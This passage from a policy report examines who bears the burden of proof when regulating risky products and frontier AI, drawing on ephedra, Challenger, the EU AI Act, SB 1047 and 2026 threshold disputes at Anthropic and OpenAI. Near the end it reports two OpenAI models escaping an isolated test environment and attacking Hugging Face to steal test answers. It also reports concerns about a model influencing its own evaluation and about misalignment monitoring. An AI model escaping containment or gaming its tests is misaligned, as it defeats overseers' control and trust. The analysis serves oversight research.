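| August 2006 | An appeals court upholds the whole ban | 11 years 9 months |
| May 2007 | The Supreme Court declines to hear the case | 12 years 6 months |

The product stayed on sale for the first nine and a half of those years. When the FDA made its 1997 proposal, it had more than 800 reports of illness and injury. Congress's auditors reviewed the proposal in 1999. They agreed that the reports justified looking into the problem, but criticised the FDA for basing its dose limit on only 13 of them. Such reports are weak evidence, because some people who take a popular supplement will have heart attacks for other reasons, and nobody knows how many users had no trouble.

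A government-commissioned RAND review of controlled trials, published in February 2003, found that ephedra and ephedrine raised the odds of symptoms such as heart palpitations by two to four times. But even combined, the trials had too few participants to reveal a serious harm that affected fewer than about one user in 1,000. With millions of users, a harm rarer than that could still injure many people.

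The government had the burdens of both proof and production, but some of the evidence it lacked was in a company's files. Metabolife, a leading seller, had told the FDA in the late 1990s that it knew of no serious injuries. In 2002, during a criminal investigation, it handed over thousands of records of calls from customers. Congress's auditors found 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths in those records. Supplement makers had no duty to send such reports to the FDA at the time; Congress created one in 2006. A duty to disclose would probably have shortened this dispute, even with the burden of proof still on the government.

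The FDA finally won by weighing ephedra's risk against its benefit. It argued that ephedra brought little more than modest, short-term weight loss, so even a fairly small risk of a stroke was unreasonable. The Utah judge objected that this made companies show a benefit before selling a supplement, reversing the burden Congress had chosen. She also found that the FDA had not proved that a daily dose of 10 milligrams or less was dangerous. The appeals court disagreed on both points, holding that judging whether a risk is unreasonable requires considering the benefit, and that the FDA had proved its case by a preponderance of the evidence.

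The delay had other causes besides the burden of proof. The FDA's first proposal was poorly supported, and the industry lobbied hard. The 1994 Act allowed the health secretary to ban a supplement immediately as an imminent hazard, but no secretary used that power against ephedra. No similar product went through the same dispute under the drug rules at the same time, so we can't tell from the dates how many of the ten years were due to the rule. Still, a rule that requires evidence of danger can leave a product on sale for a decade while the evidence builds up.

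The case also shows that a government needs to decide whether it must prove danger for each product or for a whole class. The FDA might never have finished if it had needed separate proof for every dose and recipe, but its ban covered all supplements containing ephedrine or related compounds. A rule for AI could likewise cover every model at least as capable as the one that regulators had shown to be dangerous.

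Evidence against ephedra was much easier to accumulate than evidence against an AI model would be, though. Ephedra contained the same stimulants in 2004 as in 1994, so a report from 1994 was still relevant ten years later, whereas ten-year-old evidence about AI would concern systems that nobody uses any more. Ephedra also injured people one at a time, so the FDA could count injuries, which it could not do if the harm came as a single catastrophe.

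### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints would be too stiff in the cold to keep hot gas in. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast implied about 30°F (−1°C) for Challenger's. Challenger launched at 11:38 a.m. on 28 January and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, which published its report that June.

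The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Florida time. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended delaying the launch until the joints were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers challenged the data, and one said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. The company's most senior manager there told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its advice and faxed a signed recommendation to launch at 11:45 p.m., three hours after the call began.

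Before a launch, Thiokol normally had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, its expert on the seals, told the Commission that this time the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", which he called the reverse of the usual position. Lund said much the same, and admitted that he had not recognised the change until days later. The people on the call had begun to treat the launch as the default and the objection as the claim that needed proof, although nobody had amended a rule.

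Neither the engineers nor NASA could have met a high standard of evidence that night. Every earlier shuttle had come back, including those with damaged seals, so the engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. NASA could not prove that they would hold either, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. The launch was therefore in the grey zone, and the decision depended on which side had the burden of proof.

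The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The call focused on flights with damaged seals, and because one of those flights had taken place in warm weather, temperature did not seem to matter much. The Commission looked at all the flights and found heat damage to seals on all four with joints below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300 (by Fisher's exact test). This was strong evidence that cold damaged the seals. It did not prove that the next flight would end in disaster, but it would have been more than enough for a reviewer who was asked whether the launch was safe to say no.

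The Commission found a serious flaw in NASA's launch decision process. It concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at NASA's urging and against the views of its engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". The officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers had objected.

The default against launching had also been weakening for months. After an earlier flight came back with badly eroded seals, NASA formally barred further launches until someone dealt with the problem. A manager then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Launches still formally required a good reason to go ahead, but each safe return was treated as the reason for the next waiver.

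The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers were following NASA's normal practice of demanding numerical evidence for any technical argument. NASA had already approved the boosters for flight, so the engineers were asking for a change. Her account makes the managers look less reckless, but the problem remains that once an organisation has approved something, a routine demand for evidence falls on whoever wants to stop it.

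The same thing could happen at an AI company whose policy requires an affirmative case for safety. Once a release date is set and earlier models have caused no disaster, executives may ask a worried tester to prove that the new one is dangerous. An outsider who read only the policy would not notice that the burden of proof had been reversed. A written record of each objection, sent directly to the final decision-maker, would make the reversal harder to hide, though executives could still demand proof of danger.

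The Challenger case is weaker evidence than the chemical reviews because people investigated this meeting only after seven deaths. Nobody examined the meetings where managers demanded the same proof and the flight went well, so the case can't show how often shifting the burden of proof leads to harm. It is also a misleading guide to what a delay can achieve for AI. The engineers were waiting for warmer weather, which might have removed the danger within days, but waiting alone does not make an AI model safer in that way. An AI company's next model may also have abilities that no earlier model had, whereas the next shuttle would have had the same joints, with the same flight history.

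## Presumptions, provisional safeguards and deadlines

A law can move the burden of proof to the developer during a dispute, once a system meets some easily checked condition. It can also require little evidence for cheap safeguards and much more for a halt, or set a date on which a halt ends. These rules affect both how long a dispute lasts and how much risk people bear in the meantime, and sometimes they improve one but worsen the other.

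### The presumption in the EU AI Act

Under a rebuttable presumption, the authorities treat a claim as true once they have established a simpler fact, until somebody shows that the claim is false. The EU's AI Act uses one for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The danger threshold is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model reaches it must assess and reduce the risks and secure the model against attack, but doesn't have to halt.

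Computing power is easier to measure than capabilities. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to this presumption or to the procedure for contesting it.

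Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has to start that procedure by notifying the Commission within two weeks of passing the figure, or of learning that it will. Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025 tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the computers in advance anyway. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission well before anyone can test the finished model.

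With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. In practice it has to show, using actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission advises adding details such as the model's size, data and training methods. The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so a model that would have been classified as presenting systemic risks one year might not be the next. Planned safeguards don't help the developer's case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

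The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its guidelines give the developer "the burden of adducing evidence", which is a burden of production. The developer also has the burden of proof, because Article 52 requires the Commission to reject arguments that are poorly substantiated and fail to demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risk. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

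The dispute could last a long time, since Article 52 gives the developer two weeks but sets no deadline for the Commission. The extra duties, however, apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and contesting the classification does not suspend them. The developer therefore gains little by prolonging the dispute, and the public has whatever protection the duties provide in the meantime. But the developer may still sell the model, so the presumption does little for anyone who thinks the model is too dangerous to sell.

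For models below the threshold, the Commission bears the burden of proof. It can designate a model as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, only if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. If one developer uses 1.1 × 10^25 operations and another uses 0.9 × 10^25, their models might be equally capable, but only the first developer bears the burden of proof.

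The developer of a designated model must wait at least six months after the designation before requesting a reassessment, and the request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A company that released a new model every 12 weeks would have released two successors before it could make its first request. Article 52 provides for reassessment only of designated models, so a developer that has lost its challenge to the presumption has no right to request one.

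A trigger based on computing power also goes out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider updating it and to set up a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. If most models above the threshold are fairly ordinary, the presumption will mainly produce false alarms, and officials will spend their time on developers' challenges. Heim and Koessler,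 cited by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

A developer with these extra duties can comply by following the code of practice, which is voluntary. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, signatories decide whether to proceed with development, release and use based on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must take steps such as withholding or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, then assess the model again. This is an evidence-of-safety rule that covers training and internal use as well as release. Safeguards count in this assessment, but not when a developer contests the classification.

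The developer must also allow a safety margin for weaknesses in its evidence. For example, its tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities, or users may find ways around the safeguards. A developer that would accept a doubling of novices' success rate might therefore stop if its trials showed a 50% increase. Before release, it must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a detailed justification and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

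But under the code, each developer writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. No outsider has to agree before the release, so a company can settle an internal disagreement in an afternoon. The AI Office may object later, but that dispute could take longer, and people could be using the model in the meantime.

### California's "positive safety determination"

An early version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, split the burdens between the developer and the state. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes this version, dated 20 March. Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required it to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close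 to having, a hazardous capability, such as making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer would have had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications, and to certify its determination under penalty of perjury.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train or release the model unless an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. It had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and test the model after training. The Attorney General could obtain a court-ordered shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

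The developer therefore had to prove safety to escape the safeguards, while the state had to prove something close to actual danger to force a shutdown. A model that neither side could prove safe or dangerous could have stayed in use under safeguards for years, as long as the developer certified its compliance annually and judged that no unreasonable risk remained. Neither side had to resolve whether the model was dangerous, but the public would have been better protected in the meantime than under a rule that simply required evidence of danger before safeguards applied.

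The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) softened the wording, replacing "require" with "authorize" and the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". Developers no longer had to make a determination, but they could claim the exemption to avoid the other duties. The test hardly changed, and developers that failed it still had to apply the safeguards, so the burden of proof did not shift.

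A committee of the California Assembly later proposed removing the exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028. The committee presented the amendments as strengthening the bill, and in one respect they did, because a developer could no longer exempt itself by judging its own model harmless. But removing the exemption also removed the bill's clearest statement of what a developer had to rule out. Clymer and colleagues had found even that statement too vague and wanted to know what evidence would satisfy it.

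The version of the bill that the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described in July called for a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. This standard is easier to meet than one that requires ruling out a capability, since a developer can give that assurance even for a very capable model if its safeguards are good enough. In August, Wiener amended the bill again after advice from industry and dropped the state division that would have overseen developers, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

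### More evidence for harsher measures

The March draft was a scaled response, in which the state needed more evidence for a shutdown than for safeguards. The EU's system is partly scaled too. The presumption alone triggers the general duties, but under *Article 93* the European Commission may request specific safeguards only after its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article sets no such standard for restricting or recalling a model, beyond the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The EU's principle of proportionality should still lead the Commission to want stronger evidence for a recall. The Commission can also make a developer's promised safeguards binding and close the case without settling whether the model was dangerous.

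The error-cost formula justifies such a scale because low-burden, removable safeguards like those for Claude Opus 4 are worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger (p) than a halt is.

The formula also helps explain why companies resist halts, because a company may count only its own losses. In the earlier example, a missed danger causes 100 units of harm, unnecessary safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit and an unnecessary halt causes a loss of 25. Suppose the developer would bear only 5 of the 100 units but all the losses from either precaution. The table shows how high p must be before each precaution is worthwhile.

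| Whose losses count | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 1% | 20% |
| The developer's, if its rivals must do the same | 17% | 83% |
| The developer's, if it acts alone and prevents only a tenth of the harm | 67% | 98% |

If p is 30%, both precautions are worthwhile for society. A developer whose rivals face the same rule would accept the safeguards but oppose the halt, while a developer acting alone would want neither. Real companies also benefit from safeguards in other ways, such as by gaining customers' trust, so they probably accept them on weaker evidence than the table implies. A company that halts alone gets few of these benefits and may lose customers to a rival.

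Safeguards also raise the standard of evidence for a halt. If they prevent 90% of the harm, a halt can prevent only the remaining 10 units, and society's cut-off for a halt rises from 20% to 71%. If they prevent only half the harm, it rises to 33%. The dispute is then partly about how well the safeguards work, and a developer that exaggerates their effectiveness could avoid a justified halt.

A scaled response can reduce the harm done during a dispute even if it doesn't shorten the dispute. In the earlier sequential test, the reviewer starts with a 50% probability of danger, which is enough to justify safeguards on the first day. If the model is dangerous, showing this to the 95% standard still takes about 12 weeks on average, and may take longer if the safeguards make everyone feel less urgency. If the model does 10 units of harm a week without safeguards and they prevent 90% of it, it does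 12 units of harm over those 12 weeks instead of 120. The benefit disappears if users can remove the safeguards, as they can with a model whose weights they have downloaded.

### A 90-day halt

A deadline guarantees a decision date, but the rule must also specify what happens if nobody has proved anything by then. A halt could lapse unless someone has shown danger, or continue until someone has shown safety. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, propose an open-ended prohibition above a certain level of risk, to last "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available".

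Suppose a regulator blocks a model's release for 90 days. As in the earlier example, 10% of novices succeed at a task with a safe model and 20% with a dangerous one. The reviewer starts with even odds, and either side needs 95% confidence to win. Recruiting the novices and preparing the laboratory takes ten weeks, which is quick compared with the Active Site trial. That leaves time for 12 trials at five a week, plus a few days to check the results.

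Those trials can't show that the model is safe. Even if all 12 participants fail, the probability of danger falls only to about 20%, and showing safety takes at least 25 failures. The trials could show that the model is dangerous, but that takes five successes in the first nine trials or six in all 12, and a dangerous model would produce one of those results only about 3% of the time. The most likely result is one success if the model is safe, which leaves the probability of danger at 35%, or two if it is dangerous, which leaves it at 55%.

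On day 90, therefore, a halt that lapses by default will almost always end, even if the model is dangerous, while a halt that lasts until someone shows safety will always continue, even if the model is safe. If the trials go on at the same pace, settling the question will take roughly another 10 weeks for a dangerous model and 12 for a safe one. Suppose a dangerous model in use does 10 units of harm a week, and withholding a safe one loses 1 unit of benefit a week. If the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, the average loss over that time is about 50 units if the halt lapses and about 6 if it continues. If the trials stop when the halt lapses, the harm from a dangerous model could continue for much longer.

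A developer that expects the halt to lapse also has a reason to delay. If it takes two extra weeks to hand over the model, there is time for only two trials. The regulator could prevent this by pausing the deadline whenever it is waiting on the developer, though such pauses can extend a deadline considerably, as they have in EPA's 90-day chemical reviews.

The regulator could instead decide on day 90 using its best estimate of the probability of danger, without requiring 95% confidence from either side. Given the costs assumed earlier and safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm, it would extend the halt only if that probability was above 71%. Three successes in 12 trials raise the probability to about 73%, so the regulator would extend the halt after three or more successes and otherwise let the developer release the model with safeguards. This rule would extend the halt for 44% of dangerous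 models and 11% of safe ones. Because more than half of the dangerous models could be released, the rule depends on the safeguards working about as well as the regulator believed.

Clymer and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which the developer would need a new assessment, much as operators in other industries renew their certificates. The developer would then have the burden of proof again at each renewal, and could not rely for years on tests run before people learned how to get more out of the model. The rule would have to specify whether the model could stay in use during the renewal review, because otherwise a slow review could halt its use once the approval expired.

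### Who judges the evidence

The developer can usually judge fastest because it already has the model and the data, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. The code of practice tries to reduce this conflict of interest by dividing responsibilities inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign risk ownership, oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance. An employee who checks a colleague's work may be more objective than the colleague, but both work for the company that wants to release the model.

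Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers also make judgements they don't have to disclose, such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Outsiders could then see, for example, that a developer had stopped after 12 trials when 12 could never have settled the question, but they could not require it to run more.

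A paid outside reviewer has less at stake in a single release but may want to be hired again. The developer may also be able to approach several reviewers until one approves. If each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of approving a dangerous model, a developer that can approach three has a 66% chance of at least one approval. A public body could prevent this by assigning reviewers itself or by making developers disclose every reviewer they approached. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop the AI Office held on the qualifications and independence of such reviewers. When independent evaluators study a released model, the code normally bars the developer from delaying publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, which still allows up to six weeks in which people use the model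 without knowing what the evaluators found.

A public authority can be more independent and can compel a company to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit.

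More staff would shorten the wait for a decision but might not make the evidence conclusive. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. They nevertheless propose giving a network of such institutes the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. An institute with that power would need a rule, set in advance, on whether doubt is a reason to pause. Otherwise, each disputed case would begin with an argument about the burden of proof.

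Different parties can decide on different precautions. A developer can safely be allowed to add safeguards on its own, since it can do so within days and a mistake does little harm. It has a much stronger interest in removing safeguards or ending a halt, so those decisions are better left to a public authority working to a deadline.

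## Disputed threshold decisions at AI companies in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly had to judge whether their own models had crossed a danger threshold, and outsiders disputed several of their decisions. The burden of proof was sometimes on the company to show that a model was below the threshold and sometimes on its critics to show that it was above, and OpenAI used both rules for one model on the same day.

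### Claude Opus 4.6 and the entry-level researcher

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, while its 2025 policy was still in force. The question was whether the model had crossed the policy's threshold of being able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it required a safety argument about unintended goals and a security standard that Anthropic already met, but did not require a halt.

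Most of the automated tests had stopped being useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Opus 4.6, describes one test in which the model has to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with Anthropic's standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set, so better tools alone more than doubled the result. It scored 0.61 on a collection of small research projects, where Anthropic could have confidently ruled out the threshold only if the score had been below 0.60. Yet it solved slightly fewer than half of 45 hard software problems, just below the mark for a much lower threshold.

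Anthropic's main evidence was a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on better tools would probably turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the other five had given answers elsewhere that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace a researcher.

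The follow-up was reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who said no. If some of them had also misread the question, correcting only the yes answers would bias the result towards finding that the threshold had not been crossed. The survey was also small. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample and all had said no from the start, up to 17% of all technical staff could have said yes (the 95% upper bound). Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many yes answers would count as a crossing.

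Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested it. The company acknowledged that a model with dangerous goals could influence its own evaluation this way, though it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had the burden of proving that its model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that the model had not crossed it. But Anthropic also wrote that it was in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and that the distance to the threshold was unclear, so it had hardly shown that the model was far enough below.

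In practice, Anthropic acted much as if it had failed to prove that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. On 10 February, it said that ruling out the threshold took more subjective judgement than it would like, and published the kind of safety argument that crossing it would have required. It had promised to publish such an argument when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. When the argument came out, Opus 4.6 was on sale and in heavy use inside the company.

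Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk of a new model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". One reason was that the model was similar to Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without seeing signs of dangerous goals. Anthropic admitted that this reasoning would not work for every future model, because it depends on experience with a predecessor that is not dramatically less capable.

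METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion on 12 March but found several of the supporting claims weak. It saw a risk that Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had made the results less reliable. It was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist on the day of release, so if a rule had required METR's agreement before release, METR would have had a weaker case to judge.

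Nobody settled whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. On 24 February, two weeks after announcing its finding, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one in its rewritten policy, so the question no longer applied.

### A threshold reworded twice

The new threshold covered AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In its first risk report, also from February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research was very low. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its judgement that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR made the same judgement in its updated review.

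METR was judging whether Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion, which could still be true. If Anthropic had needed an independent reviewer's approval to continue, METR's verdict would have gone against it, but the verdict had no such effect under the February policy. The verdict came three months after the release of Opus 4.6, when Anthropic had already published its safety tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

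Meanwhile, Anthropic was changing the threshold. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean either that AI progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. This is harder to reach, because doubling the research effort doesn't necessarily double the progress. In the survey of 16 staff, the median estimate of how much Opus 4.6 increased productivity was 100%, which is a doubling. On the reading Anthropic rejected, its own staff's median estimate would have put the company right at the threshold. (These were 16 people's guesses about themselves, and they ranged from 30% to 700%.)

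Anthropic changed the wording again on 8 July. AI tools that only keep progress at its old pace no longer count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been half as fast without them. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and progress that AI only keeps steady may well stay steady.

Anthropic had a sensible reason for each change and logged both publicly. Still, both changes ruled out an interpretation under which it would have crossed the threshold sooner, and the second took effect a week before the date of the models that METR later reviewed. Anyone trying to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold had to prove more in July than in March, although the same side still had the burden of proof. When METR and Anthropic disagreed that autumn over whether progress had doubled, they were arguing about the July wording.

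### METR's October review of misalignment risk

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives wide access to, and that are skilled enough at acting covertly to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Because plausibility is enough, a system can reach this threshold fairly early. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage, and accepts that the first arguments may rely heavily on what the systems can't do.

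In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR reviewed the report's section on this risk on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

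Whether Anthropic met its burden therefore depends on the standard of proof. METR's best guess would support a finding that the risk was probably low, but Anthropic was far from proving with confidence that it was. The models stayed in use, and the question has not been settled.

### Two rules for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The first question was whether it had reached the company's High threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

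According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In one test, which uses simulated computer networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with about 53% for its predecessor. But OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a well-protected target. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges that involved planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

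For this question, OpenAI required evidence of safety. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High level, but it could not rule it out, so it released the model with the safeguards for that level. These included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, and identity checks for people who often used the riskiest features. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which sounds as if OpenAI had proved the capability.

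The second question was whether OpenAI also needed safeguards against the model itself when its own staff used it. A model that is good at hacking might be able to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this could not prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard.

OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, seemed to require further safeguards for any High model used internally. The company called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust test for that ability and no settled cut-off, so it relied on expert judgement and substitute tests, such as one of command-line tasks. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy.

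OpenAI was uncertain about both the model's hacking skill and its long-range autonomy, but it treated the uncertainty in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had the dangerous level of hacking skill because it could not show otherwise, and that the model lacked long-range autonomy because nobody had shown that it had it. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the way it treated hacking, the lack of a robust test would have been a reason to add the further safeguards. If it had required proof of dangerous hacking skill, it could have released the model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

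It may be reasonable to require both hacking skill and autonomy before adding safeguards, since a model that hacks well but can't work alone for long is less dangerous. But that doesn't explain why doubt about autonomy should count against adding them. A practical explanation seems more likely, which is that OpenAI had spent months preparing its protections against misuse but was still developing the ones for internal use.

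OpenAI's own report also contained signs of long-range autonomy. Its testers thought the network results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. Together, these observations would have made long-range autonomy hard to rule out, though neither proves that OpenAI was wrong, because there was no agreed cut-off.

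The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. Since January, the law has required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and barred misleading statements about compliance. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove that one of its models lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

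If the Attorney General sued, the state would presumably have to prove that OpenAI had broken its framework, so ambiguous wording would help OpenAI, which wrote it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and points out that no independent body could have resolved the dispute before the release. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, but the criticism about independent review holds whichever reading of the framework is right. GPT-5.3-Codex stayed in use, and newer models soon replaced it at the frontier.

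### The July breach

The question of autonomy arose again in July 2026, when two of OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger system that it had not released. They used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

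The threshold in dispute was now Critical, the level above High. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

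Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models had crossed the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a plain reading of the policy suggested that they had, but he saw room for dispute because the flaws the models exploited might not have been severe enough. The breach fits the second route to Critical better than the first, though people could still argue about how well protected Hugging Face was and how new the attack was.

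In practice, the critics had to prove danger, and nobody had specified how strong their evidence had to be. OpenAI kept its High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical standard, but promised a technical report after its review. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. He was asking OpenAI to take on the burden of production, the duty to present evidence, since only OpenAI had the records.

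OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately paused frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI took these steps in response to the breach, without conceding that either model was Critical.

On 7 August, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 1 September, it called a different model the first it had designated Critical, so it had evidently not given the unreleased system that rating either. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement why the breach fell short of Critical, and outsiders still could not check its judgment that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor the unreleased system had reached that threshold.

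### What OpenAI paused over Astra

Thirteen days after Nolan's article, OpenAI applied an evidence-of-safety rule to Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Axios broke the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

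OpenAI's announcements of August and September describe three pauses, which are easy to confuse.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some training for Astra | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks; OpenAI gave no exact dates | Better isolation, wider monitoring and stronger alignment training |
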